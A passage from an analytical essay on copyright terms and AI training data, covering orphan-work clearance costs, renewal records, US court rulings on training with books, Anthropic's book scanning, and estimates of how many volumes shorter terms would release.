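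The table multiplies these costs by a million and adds the scanning estimate from the first section for comparison.

| What the money buys | Cost per title | Cost for a million titles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search for the owner, at Cornell's cost | $146 | $146 million |
| An attempt to get permission, at the cost of Carnegie Mellon's first study | $47 | $47 million |
| A permission, at the cost of Carnegie Mellon's first study | $200 | $200 million |
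| A permission, at the cost of Carnegie Mellon's second study | $78 | $78 million |
| A scan, at Google's estimated cost | $16 | $16 million |

At Cornell's rate, a million searches would take about five million hours, or nearly 2,800 people working full-time for a year, and would fail to find an owner for 580,000 of the books. At the first study's success rate, a library would have to make about four million requests to get a million permissions. These figures date from around 2000. A large project would save money on big publishers, because one letter can cover thousands of books, but it would save little on authors' families, who usually own only a few titles each. Software could now do much of the searching for less than a librarian's wage, but it could not make an owner reply or check a publisher's paper files.

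Seeking permission also takes time. In the first study, publishers that said yes took 101 days on average, and more than 60% of the publishers needed a second or third letter. The librarians also paid the Copyright Office $150 to look up seven titles, and after 15 weeks it had found one.

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2015 report states that only 22% of the publishers in the first study could be found, which makes the results look much worse than they were. The report seems to have confused this with the study's overall success rate in getting permission, which Troll Covey gives as 22% in a conference briefing. The real figures were still bad enough to deter most libraries. In *Are digital laws making or breaking digital libraries*, White writes that a significant proportion of large digitisation projects have kept to out-of-copyright works since the 1990s, which hegives as a pragmatic response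 to the time and expense of clearing rights.

### A 28-year term with an option to renew

The US came close to testing a shorter term with books published before 1964. Their copyright ended after 28 years unless the owner filed for renewal during the 28th year. The owner of a book published in June 1940, for example, had from June 1967 to June 1968 to decide whether a second term was worth the paperwork and the fee. Most owners did not file, though estimates of how many vary widely.

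The lowest estimate of the renewal rate comes from Barbara Ringer, who studied renewal for the Copyright Office in 1960. She divided the 3,942 renewals filed between July 1958 and June 1959 by the 57,065 works registered in fiscal year 1932, and got 7%. People have often cited her study as evidence that 93% of American books from 1923 to 1963 are in the public domain. *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932* (Carlstone, Stein and colleagues, 2018) returned to her sources and found that the registration class she used for the denominator, Class A, included thousands of items that were not books. It put the renewal rate for books alone at 26% to 33%.

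The New York Public Library reached a similar figure from the registration records, which the Copyright Office had published as printed catalogues that were available only as scanned images. NYPL's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) describes how the library had a contractor convert every volume on books from those years into structured data, finishing in May 2019. The library's Greg Cram later said an initial overview showed that 65% to 75% of owners had not renewed, according to infoDOCKET's *Librarians Are Finding Thousands Of Books No Longer Protected By Copyright Law* (2023), which implies a renewal rate of 25% to 35%. Two separate estimates therefore put the rate at roughly 30%, and Ringer's 7% is no longer a sensible figure for books.

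A renewal also put a more recent name on record. For a book from 1940, the renewal record shows who claimed the copyright around 1968. That gives a searcher a better start than the title page, though it doesn't show who owns the copyright now.

### Confirming that a copyright lapsed

An unrenewed book is in the public domain even if nobody has noticed, but a cautious library will not publish the scan until somebody has checked. HathiTrust's books are checked through a project that the University of Michigan began with a federal grant. Reviewers examine American books from 1923 to 1963 one at a time, looking for either of two reasons a book could be in the public domain. It may never have gained copyright, for example because the publisher left out the notice. Or the owner may have failed to renew, in which case the records for the book's 28th year should contain no entry for it. The second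 test requires confirming that no renewal exists, so a careless reviewer could miss one filed under a changed title.

By early 2011 the reviewers had checked more than 100,000 titles and found 55% in the public domain. Most of the rest were under copyright, but the reviewers could not settle some without more information. Wilkin reports that the public-domain share hardly changed from month to month or from one library's books to another's. At the project's request, the Copyright Office analysed a random sample of the reviewers' decisions, and the analysis confirmed that they were reliable.

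The 55% is lower than the New York Public Library's 65% to 75%, even though it includes books that never had copyright. The undecided books explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that books their owners later thought worth renewing made up a larger share of what research libraries bought than of all registered books.

In about two years, the reviewers and their partner libraries settled the status of most of 100,000 titles, while Carnegie Mellon spent two years seeking permission for 277. The reviewers had more staff, but their task was also much easier because they only had to check a public record and didn't have to find an owner.

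For foreign books, a missing renewal proves much less. The Online Books Page's *How Can I Tell Whether a Copyright Was Renewed?* notes that some books first published abroad by non-Americans were exempt from renewal, and that others have had their copyrights restored. A 1994 statute implementing a world trade agreement restored US copyright on 1 January 1996 to foreign works that had lost it through a missed formality, if they were still protected in their home country. For example, if nobody renewed a British novel published in 1950 whose author died in 1980, its US copyright ended in 1978, was restored in 1996, and will now last until the end of 2045.

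A reviewer who finds no renewal for such a novel must find out where it was first published, whether an American edition appeared at about the same time, and whether it was still under copyright in its home country in 1996. The last step usually requires knowing when the author died. Carnegie Mellon's librarians consulted the university's lawyers about their foreign books, gave up on many of them, and treated those as under copyright. The difficulty with foreign books limits how many works can be cleared using renewal records, since more than half of HathiTrust's volumes are in languages other than English.

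The renewal check also matters for fewer books each year. Every US book from 1930 or earlier is now in the public domain, whether or not its copyright was renewed, but renewal still makes a large difference for books from 1931 to 1963. An unrenewed book from 1963 has been in the public domain since the end of 1991, while a renewed one stays under copyright until the end of 2058.

### Why owners did not renew

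The simplest explanation for the lapses is that after 28 years most books earned too little to justify the paperwork. If so, the renewal record is strong evidence that a short term costs most owners almost nothing. But some owners missed the deadline by mistake. Before passing the 1976 Act, Congress heard substantial evidence that formalities such as renewal were a "trap for the unwary" and had destroyed many valuable copyrights. It made renewal automatic in 1992 for the same reason. According to Troll Covey, it is impossible to know how many lapses were deliberate.

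If 70% of owners did not renew, more than two in seven of those lapses would have to be mistakes before the owners who chose not to renew became a minority of all owners. With HathiTrust's lower figure of 55%, the threshold is one in eleven. Mistakes were probably less common for books that still earned money, because their publishers had a reason to keep track of the date. So the record supports the claim that most owners did not value a second term enough to file for it, but it does not show that lapsing was harmless to every owner.

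Some copyrights must also have lapsed because nobody was left to renew them. By the 28th year the publisher might have closed, or the author might have died without telling the family about the copyright. The same events create orphans today, but under the old rule such a book entered the public domain automatically.

Owners who let their copyrights lapse between 1951 and 1991 were mostly thinking about printed editions. Today, an ebook costs almost nothing to keep on sale, and a company might one day pay to train on the text, so more owners might pay a small fee to renew. The old renewal rates may therefore be an unreliable guide to present-day books and to the effects of current proposals to bring renewal back. A flat 28-year term would have gone further than the old rule by also ending the copyrights of the roughly 30% of owners who filed for renewal.

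## What AI developers may already do with books under copyright

A company may be able to train a model on an old novel without finding the copyright owner. It can buy a second-hand copy, scan it, and train on the scan without showing it to anyone. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic had acted lawfully when it did this with books still under copyright. If he was right, any developer that can find a used copy of an out-of-print book and pay to scan it may already train on it. A shorter copyright term would then give that developer little more.

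The judge ruled under fair use, which US courts decide case by case on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market. Purpose and market effect usually matter most. Judges call copying transformative when its purpose is quite different from the original's, and transformative copying is more likely to be fair.

### Google's scans and Anthropic's library

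Much of the later argument goes back to *Authors Guild v. Google*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2015. Google had borrowed books from libraries and scanned them whole. It let the public search the text and see short snippets around the search terms, and it let each library download copies of the books it had supplied. The court found that all of this was fair use. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) explains that the court asked whether Google had revealed enough of a book to compete with the book itself, and found that a few snippets did not. It hardly mattered that Google had copied every page, since the public could see so little.

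Ten years later Judge William Alsup applied this to language models. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic over nine of their books. In his order of 23 June 2025, Alsup ruled separately on training, on scanning books the company had bought, and on downloading pirated copies.

Alsup held that training was fair use. He called its purpose "transformative — spectacularly so" and compared the model to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. The authors argued that trained models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed that they would, but said that one could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also assumed that a market in training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. The authors never alleged that Claude had given a user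 an infringing passage, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup wrote that it would have been a different case if the outputs had infringed, which is an important limit on his ruling.

Alsup approved the scanning on narrower grounds. Anthropic owned the paper books and could keep them indefinitely. It replaced each one with a file, destroyed the paper, and gave the file to nobody outside the company, so the number of copies never rose. Alsup treated the file as if it were the paper book. He contrasted this with Napster, the music-sharing service, whose defenders had also talked of moving recordings from one format to another while strangers were sharing millions of copies.

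Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries and meant to keep them forever, including those it had decided not to train on. Alsup held that this was not fair use, and doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale. But he noted that the case did not involve works that nobody could buy or borrow. He therefore did not decide what a developer may do with out-of-print books with no copies for sale, the one kind that a developer can't buy and scan.

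### What the settlement left undecided

Anthropic settled instead of going to trial over the pirated copies. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that federal judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín had approved the $1.5 billion settlement, or about $3,000 per book. According to the *Order on Final Approval* (2026), she considered submissions from 54 people who belonged to the class or thought they might.

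Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that claimants filed for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. After lawyers' fees and costs, the settlement pays about $3,127 per claimed work, which author and publisher normally split equally if their contract is still in force. The settlement excluded books with unregistered copyrights.

These figures also give some indication of how many owners are missing. Nobody claimed 41,970 of the listed works, or 8.7%, even with around $3,000 on offer for each. That share is far below the orphan rates in the previous section, but registration had put a name on record for every listed book, and a large publicity campaign by authors' groups and publishers had told many owners about the money. Unregistered books from small, long-closed publishers would surely have gone unclaimed more often.

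The deal is not quite final. By early September, law firms that did not officially represent the class had filed two appeals about fees, and a class member had filed a third that also objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. A hundred authors and publishers had opted out and sued separately.

The settlement paid compensation for piracy. It matters for training mainly because it ended the case before an appeals court could review what Alsup had said about training and scanning. His order is the decision of one trial judge, and no other court has to follow it.

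### Meta's victory and the flooded market

Two days after Alsup ruled, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a group of authors had sued Meta over training its Llama models on their books. He agreed that training is highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he wrote that in most cases developers would need to pay for the books they train on.

Chhabria's reason was a theory called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce enormous numbers of new ones. Even if none of the new books copies a sentence, together they could take sales from the human authors whose work the model learned from, which would weaken the incentive to write. The authors suing Meta had barely raised this argument, and Chhabria ruled against them for lack of evidence. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that Ta-Nehisi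 Coates, Junot Díaz and others asked him in June 2026 to authorise an appeal.

The two judges agree about the purpose of training but disagree about its effect on the market. The disagreement matters less for out-of-print books than for others. Market dilution is a serious worry for someone who writes romances for a living today, but it is hard to see how it could hurt the 1970 novel from the earlier examples, which has no sales to lose. The author's daughter could still argue that she had lost a licence fee, or that a flood of cheap fiction makes a reissue less likely, but both claims are speculative. If Chhabria's view prevails, forgotten books may well be among the safest to train on. I would not put it more strongly, because a company trains on millions of books at once and a court may not sort them by sales.

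The US government has sided with Alsup. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, which combines suits by newspapers and book authors. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes the brief as advisory, and apparently the government's first in the AI training cases.

The Justice Department argued that Chhabria had treated two different uses as one. It said that training copies whole works without showing the public anything, and that the answers a chatbot does show the public mostly don't resemble any protected work. A writer also has no copyright in a genre. The brief gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. On Chhabria's reasoning, the Department wrote, she would have owed Hemingway something each time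 she published.

The example illustrates the legal point well, but it passes over the part of Chhabria's argument that depends on scale, since a single writer like Didion could not flood the market for American fiction. The brief is also open about its politics and begins with the government's interest in AI dominance and national security, but its legal argument doesn't depend on those interests. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group independent of the administration, making much the same case. The foundation warned that market dilution would let publishers veto any work that might compete with theirs.

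Walled Culture also counts nearly 200 lawsuits against AI companies, very few of them resolved. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists memoranda the company filed in the New York litigation on 4 September, including one in the Authors Guild's case.

### Why the Westlaw ruling may not reach chatbots

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company, a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Ross wanted to build a search engine to rival Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and several passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered the question. The contractor took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes,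 and the trial judge found 2,243 instances of copying so clear that no reasonable jury could doubt them.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross had used the material for a highly similar purpose and had aimed to compete directly with its owner. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

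She also noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI". It answered questions only with passages from existing court opinions. This matters because both California judges found training transformative on the ground that the models produced new text. Ross's system produced none, and the company had used a competitor's editorial work to build a similar product. Alsup had already distinguished the trial court's decision in the case because Ross's system was not generative.

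Opinions differ on how far the ruling will reach. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treats it as a bad sign for chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reasoning to be tested in the generative AI cases almost immediately.

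Books differ from headnotes in one way that hurts AI developers' case and another that helps it. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that headnotes are not very creative, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner than the chatbot companies do. A novel is much more creative, which counts against the copier. But people don't stop buying a particular forgotten novel because a chatbot exists. Competition seems to have mattered most to the Philadelphia court, so its decision probably does little to weaken Alsup's reasoning about books. The decision does show that an appeals court can treat AI training as an ordinary copyright dispute and find against the developer. The California and New York cases will go to other appeals courts, which don't have to follow it.

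### The European rule

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which means copying works to analyse them by computer. The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. The second lets anyone else, including companies, mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The reservation must be machine-readable for works online, but a notice or public declaration may be enough for a printed book. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

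This arrangement happens to suit orphan works. If the heirs to the 1970 novel don't know they own it, they will never opt out, so a company may mine the book by default. In the US, the company has to rely on a fair use defence that an heir could challenge later. It is less certain that a company may mine books with a surviving publisher, because a large publisher can reserve its rights over its whole backlist in one statement. That statement can include titles the publisher hasn't sold for decades, although the publisher may no longer own the rights to some of them.

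The scope of the exceptions for generative AI is still in dispute. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. In any case, the exceptions permit copying books for analysis but not putting the copies online.

### Project Panama

Anthropic started buying books in bulk after trying piracy and, briefly, licensing. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". According to Alsup's order, Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but didn't pursue the conversations. His team then turned to distributors and retailers, and the company spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books.

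In January 2026, The Washington Post reported on documents that the court had unsealed, as SmarterArticles recounts in *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026). Anthropic called the programme Project Panama, and a planning document described it as an effort to destructively scan every book in the world. Anthropic told staff in the same document that it did not want the work to become known. Contractors' proposals ranged from 500,000 to two million books in six months. *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (Goldin, 2026) puts the upper figure at about eleven thousand books a day.

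The programme destroyed books because loose pages were cheaper to scan. A machine can feed thousands of loose sheets an hour, while somebody has to turn the pages of a bound book. Alsup's ruling, which came more than a year after the buying started, gave the method a legal advantage too, because he approved the scans partly on the ground that the paper copies were gone. A company that kept both the book and the scan would have two copies after paying for one, and would need a different argument. It might still win, since Google's scanning also added copies and the appeals court approved it. But SmarterArticles is right that the incentive is odd, because saving the book costs more and carries more legal risk.

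### The buying in 2026

The story spread widely only in late July 2026, days after the settlement, when a post on X summarised it and Elon Musk replied. By then booksellers were receiving requests that looked similar. Fortune interviewed Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem, the Netherlands, who had received an email listing 3,001 ISBNs and taken it for spam. SmarterArticles, which also retells this interview, says the request came from 2077AI, which describes itself as a non-profit foundation in Singapore building open datasets. 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions, so AI training is a natural guess at why it wanted the books, but it is unconfirmed.

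Most of the titles on the list dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Routledge and Oxford University Press. That is an odd order for an antiquarian, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may explain the dates. Since then, nobody can be sure how much of a new web page or book a chatbot wrote. A book printed in 2021 is almost certainly free of chatbot text and still fairly up to date. Earlier books are just as free of it, so developers have a new reason to value second-hand books in general.

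A shorter term would not soon release these books. Even the 1790 Act's 14-year term, with no renewal, would keep a book from 2020 under copyright until 2034. One list is weak evidence, but if it is typical of what developers want to buy, some of what they want is recent scholarship, whereas the debate about terms of 28 or 56 years concerns older books.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the purchases. Scott Brown, the bookseller at Downtown Brown Books, told Pedersen (2026) that AI companies are destroying more books than people think. Goldin writes that buyers work through anonymous middlemen, so dealers rarely know where the books are going. If so, dealers can report unusual orders but cannot say how many of the books are cut up.

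### Rare books, rumour and the critics

SmarterArticles found almost no verifiable evidence for the most alarming claim, that AI companies are shredding the last surviving copies of eighteenth-century books. The court papers document the destruction of ordinary printed books on an industrial scale, and the Haarlem list contained modern monographs.

The rumour also makes little commercial sense. Eighteenth-century books are in the public domain, libraries have already scanned many of them, and a rare copy costs far more than its text is worth to a developer. The danger is more realistic for books that are both scarce and cheap, such as a 1955 local history with three copies for sale at $6 each. No collector wants it, and because it may still be under copyright, no library has put a scan online. A bulk order could remove all three copies without anybody noticing.

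Goldin, who trained as a librarian, makes the best case against the practice. She grants that people have always destroyed books, through wars, censorship and leaking roofs, but she objects to the secrecy here. The company discards each book after scanning it, no public list shows which titles it took, and outsiders cannot consult the scans to check what the books said. Her claim that no record exists is slightly overstated, since Alsup found that Anthropic had catalogued the books it acquired. But the catalogue is private, so her complaint is still mostly valid. Bibliographers would add that a scan preserves the text but not the evidence in the particular copy, such as bookplates, signatures and booksellers' marks.

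The defence is that many other copies exist of almost all these books, and that the used-book trade has always pulped unsold stock. Office contractors cut up and scan paper files every day, and copyright law has never required buyers to preserve their books. I find this persuasive for mass-market paperbacks, and most librarians probably would too, since they discard duplicates themselves. It is weaker for the $6 local history. It is also weak on cost, since careful scanning would add very little to a training budget in the billions, according to Musk as reported by SmarterArticles.

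### A private scan and a shared one

Suppose Anthropic bought that local history and scanned it. A clean digital file of the text would then exist, already paid for, but a university still couldn't get it from the company. The scanning ruling relied on the files staying inside the company, and Alsup noted that authors could sue separately over any copy that was released.

The table applies the US position to the 1970 novel.

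| What somebody does with the novel | While the copyright lasts | After the copyright ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys a copy, destroys it and keeps the scan | Fair use, according to Alsup | Lawful |
| Trains a model on the scan in private | Fair use according to Alsup; Chhabria would often require payment | Lawful |
| Keeps the paper book as well as the scan | Alsup did not decide; Google's scanning for search was fair | Lawful |
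| Lets the public search the text and see snippets | Fair use under the Google ruling | Lawful |
| Gives the file to another laboratory | Probably infringement | Lawful |
| Publishes the file in an open dataset | Almost certainly infringement | Lawful |

A shorter term would make the most difference in the last two rows, where the arguments that protect training offer little help. In its brief, the Justice Department defends copying whole books on the ground that training by itself makes none of them available to the public. With an open dataset, anyone could download whole books, including the novel, and read them. More limited sharing may be defensible. A library could argue that giving scans to a research group under strict security serves the same transformative purpose as training, and the Google ruling did allow each library to receive files of its own books. But neither that ruling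 nor Alsup's decides whether a library may pass a scan to somebody else, and the previous section showed how cautious library lawyers are. European law gives researchers slightly more freedom. Germany, for instance, lets them share their copies with a limited circle working on the same project, though not with the public.

A university or a small laboratory can also buy and scan books. Alsup's reasoning doesn't favour large companies, and a non-profit purpose would, if anything, help. But it is expensive for every developer to do this separately. Suppose a used copy costs $8 delivered and $4 to cut and scan (both figures are invented), so that a million titles cost $12 million. If five developers each want the same million titles, they spend $60 million and destroy five million books to produce five nearly identical sets of files. If the copyrights ended, one developer could scan the books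 for $12 million and publish the files. Anthropic would hardly notice the difference, having agreed to pay 125 times that sum over pirated books, but most university groups could not pay $12 million at all.

The supply of used copies is another limit. Heald found about 30 used copies, on average, of each reviewed title from the 1930s, which would be plenty for the AI industry. But an obscure book may have no used copies for sale, and the only copies may be in libraries that won't let anyone cut them up. A developer would then need to borrow the book, as Google did. Anthropic told the court that it could in theory have borrowed books, but Alsup did not need to rule on that.

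Smaller developers may face a further difficulty if they publish their models. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the books, and relied on the filters that kept those copies from users. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot enforce such filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters. Meta won its case even though it releases the weights of its Llama models, so releasing weights does not necessarily defeat a developer's defence. But the Munich ruling shows how a court could treat a text memorised by a model as a copy in itself, and publishing the weights would then look more like sharing the book.

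Ending the copyright would remove these risks for everyone at once, but it would not require Anthropic to publish its scans. The company could release its file of the local history or keep it private. If it kept the file private and no other copy had survived, the public would be no better off than before.

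## How many books each shorter term would release

A US copyright that runs from publication lasts until the end of a calendar year. A book published in 1930 had a 95-year term, so its copyright ended on 31 December 2025. With a term of T years, all books published in or before the year Y − T − 1 are free of copyright in year Y. Under a 28-year term, books published through 1997 (2026 − 28 − 1) would be free in 2026.

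The table shows estimates, calculated with the formula, of how many more books each of several terms would release today. The estimates are based on the assumption that the US applies the term to old and new books alike, wherever they were published. They include only books that HathiTrust already holds as scans.

| Term from publication | Free in 2026 if published by | Share of HathiTrust's books published by then | Volumes newly free | Tokens newly free |
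| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 years (present US term for older books) | 1930 | 25% | none | none |
| 75 years (US maximum before 1998) | 1950 | 35% | 0.8 million | 0.2 trillion |
| 56 years | 1969 | 50% | 2.0 million | 0.5 trillion |
| 28 years | 1997 | 84% | 5.7 million | 1.4 trillion |
| 14 years | 2011 | nearly all | 7.4 million | 1.8 trillion |

Halving the term from 56 years to 28 nearly triples the number of books released, because libraries hold far more books from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s than from the decades before. Halving it again, to 14 years, adds far fewer books, partly because libraries have scanned few books published after 2000. The last row therefore understates how many books a 14-year term would legally release.

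### The arithmetic for a 28-year term

HathiTrust holds 19 million digitised volumes (Vautour, 2026, *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books*). Many of these are not books in the ordinary sense, and others are already out of copyright, so the estimate subtracts both groups in stages.

| Step | Volumes left |
| --- | --- |
| All of HathiTrust | 19.0 million |
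| Keep the two-thirds that are books, not serials such as journals | 12.7 million |
| Remove 10% as repeats | 11.4 million |
| Keep the 59% published from 1931 to 1997 | 6.7 million |
| Remove books already free for other reasons | 6.0 million |
| Remove 5% as government documents | 5.7 million |

The share of serials comes from HathiTrust's *HTCC Duplicates Report* (2017), which gives 534,000 scans as 5.3% of the library's monographs (single books). That implies about 10.1 million monograph scans. The collection had about 13 million volumes in 2016, and HathiTrust later counted 17.6 million, so monographs made up between 57% and 78% of it. Two-thirds is a reasonable middle value.

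The same 2017 figures imply that about 16% of the monograph scans shared a catalogue number with another scan. If most of these came in pairs, removing one scan from each pair would cut the collection by about 8%. Some duplicates have different catalogue numbers, so the table uses a 10% reduction.

The dates come from Wilkin's 2011 study of orphan works, which found that 21% of HathiTrust's books were published before 1923 and another 21% from 1923 to 1963. The study's orphan percentages imply about 18% for 1964 to 1977 and 40% for later years. The estimate spreads the books evenly within each period, which places slightly too many in its early years because publishing was growing.

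Wilkin's figures also imply that roughly a third of the books came from the US. The estimate uses his public domain rates from the section on orphans, including his guesses for foreign books and for 1964 to 1977. At those rates, about 32% of the books from 1931 to 1963 and about 7% of those from 1964 to 1977 are already in the public domain. The 5% for government documents is an assumption. US federal documents never had copyright, so a shorter term would not release them.

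Harvard's public release contains 242 billion tokens in 983,004 volumes, or about 246,000 tokens per volume. At that rate, the 5.7 million volumes would hold about 1.4 trillion tokens. The volumes would represent fewer distinct titles, perhaps 4.5 million, because some titles fill several volumes.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

The largest known uncertainties are the share of serials, the number of repeats and the choice of tokenizer. The estimate ranges from 4.5 million volumes and 1.0 trillion tokens, with all three at the unfavourable end, to 7.1 million volumes and 2.1 trillion tokens, with all three at the favourable end. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so the true figure for HathiTrust's scans is probably well inside that range, unless the dates are badly wrong.

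The dates are less reliable than they look because Wilkin's distribution describes the collection as it was in 2010, and the collection has more than doubled since. *What's in the Hathi Trust?* (2022), Ben Schmidt's post on the blog Sapping Attention, reports that Harvard and the New York Public Library contributed almost nothing from after 1922 and that a large batch of books is wrongly dated 1900.

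Other catalogues give similar results. Lavoie, a researcher at the library organisation OCLC, used WorldCat to count 15.5 million editions of print books published in the US. About half were from after 1977, and two-thirds from after 1964. If editions are spread evenly within each period, about 63% date from 1931 to 1997, close to the 59% used here. Pollock calculated in *The Size of the Public Domain (Without Term Extensions)* that a 15-year term would free 75% of Cambridge University Library's books. Wilkin's dates would give about 80% for the same term at about the same time. Pollock also gives 52% for the original English term of 14 years plus a 14-year renewal, but this must be a mistake, because the 1.2 million items he lists are 35% of the 3.46 million total.

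The number of tokens per volume is harder to check. Harvard's books are mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and later books may be longer or shorter. HathiTrust's published page count does not show which, because it is exactly 350 times the number of volumes and so must be based on an assumed average. HathiTrust's later books also include many more in Chinese and Japanese, which tokenizers split differently from English.

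*Restricting Access to Books on the Internet* (David and Rubin, 2008) uses registrations in Copyright Office reports, rather than library books, to estimate how many US books would be in the public domain if Congress had never extended copyright. It projects that the changes since 1962 would keep more than 3.5 million books out of the public domain by 2027. Most of these are books whose owners would probably not have renewed them. A second calculation is for readers who cannot tell which books were renewed and so must treat every book as protected for the full 56 years. On that basis, the extensions would keep out more than 2.3 million books by 2027.

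The second figure is close to the table's 2.0 million for a 56-year term, but this is partly a coincidence. David and Rubin counted only US registrations, including pamphlets and books no library has scanned, while the table counts scans from all countries and leaves out books already in the public domain. Their 3.5 million also depends on renewal rates of 3% to 20% in nearly every year. The better estimates for books alone are around 30%, so fewer books would have lapsed than they projected.

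### Life plus 50

Leaving aside posthumous works, cutting the US term from life plus 70 years to life plus 50 would release no books until 1 January 2029. US copyright runs from the author's death only for books published since 1978, so the earliest relevant deaths were in 1978. Books published before then would need a separate cut. If Congress restored the 75-year maximum that applied to them before 1998, the books published from 1931 to 1950, which make up the 0.8 million volumes in the first table, would enter the public domain.

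In Europe, copyright runs from the author's death regardless of publication date, so a shorter term would release books immediately, but they would be spread thinly across many decades of publication. Pollock and Stepan (2010), in *The Size of the EU Public Domain*, estimated this effect for 3.46 million books in Cambridge's catalogue. For books whose authors' dates were on record, they calculated the share from each decade that was out of copyright. They lowered these shares for the rest of the catalogue, since authors with a recorded death date are more likely to have died long ago. To model a shorter term, they moved each decade's share forward by 20 years.

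| Decade of publication | Free in 2010 at life plus 70 | Free in 2010 at life plus 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900s | 65% | 90% |
| 1910s | 40% | 85% |
| 1920s | 25% | 65% |
| 1930s | 10% | 40% |
| 1940s | 6% | 25% |
| 1950s | 0% | 10% |
| 1960s | 0% | 6% |

The public domain part of the catalogue would have grown from 657,361 books to 818,130, a gain equal to 4.6% of the library's holdings. Carrying the same percentages forward to 2026 raises the gain to roughly 7%, because more books came out in the later decades. For HathiTrust's 11.4 million distinct book volumes, that gain would be about 0.8 million volumes, or 0.2 trillion tokens. A 28-year term would release about seven times as many.

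Finding the newly free books would be harder too. Under life plus 50, copyright in the 1970 novel from the earlier examples would last until the end of 2040, but a library could work this out only if it knew that the author died in 1990. Libraries mostly record authors' dates to tell apart people with the same name, and they add the birth date first. Pollock and Stepan found an author's death date for at most 43% of the books in any decade, and for 30% of those from the 1940s. They could not determine the copyright status of two-thirds of the books from the 1930s.

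At those rates, a library could use its catalogue to identify only about 240,000 to 340,000 of the 0.8 million volumes. The rest would also be out of copyright, but nobody could safely identify them. They probably include a disproportionate share of orphan works, because the deaths of authors with untraceable heirs often went unrecorded. Many of the books most in need of a shorter term would therefore benefit least from life plus 50.

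HathiTrust is cautious about opening books when it lacks these dates. Its software checks where and when each book was published. California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights and Copyright Issues* explains that the software opens US books from before 1931 to readers everywhere, but opens foreign books worldwide only if they date from before 1901. Foreign books from 1901 to 1930 open only for readers in the US. For a foreign book that nobody has reviewed, a term of life plus 70 years therefore works like a fixed term of 125 years. The software also keeps US books from 1931 to 1963 closed until a person has checked them. With a fixed 28-year term, HathiTrust could open millions of volumes without review by changing one date in the software.

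### Old books and new ones

All of these estimates assume that the cut is retroactive. If a 28-year term instead covered only books published from 1 January 2027 onward, the first of them would enter the public domain at the start of 2056.

| New term | First release if the cut covers all books | First release if it covers only new books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 years | 1 January 2027: everything up to 1970 | 1 January 2084 |
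| 28 years | 1 January 2027: everything up to 1998 | 1 January 2056 |
| 14 years | 1 January 2027: everything up to 2012 | 1 January 2042 |

A forward-only cut would also free some new books before older ones. Books published in 2027 would become free on 1 January 2056, when the old rules would have released US books only up to 1960. The 1970 novel would stay in copyright for another ten years. If an author published a book in 2026 at the age of 30 and lived to 85, its copyright would last until the end of 2151, almost a century after the 2027 books had entered the public domain.

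Congress applied its extensions to existing copyrights, and David and Rubin estimate that almost one million titles definitely received 39 extra years as a result. Whether lawmakers could shorten existing copyrights as easily is a separate legal question.

A phased cut would fall between the two. If three publication years became free each January instead of one, the public domain would catch up with a 28-year term around 2060; with ten, it would catch up by 2034. Even after that, more books would become free each year than now. The books of 1931, due in January 2027, will add fewer than 40,000 volumes that are not already free, whereas a single year's books from the late 1990s come to about 130,000.

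### What would still stand between the books and a dataset

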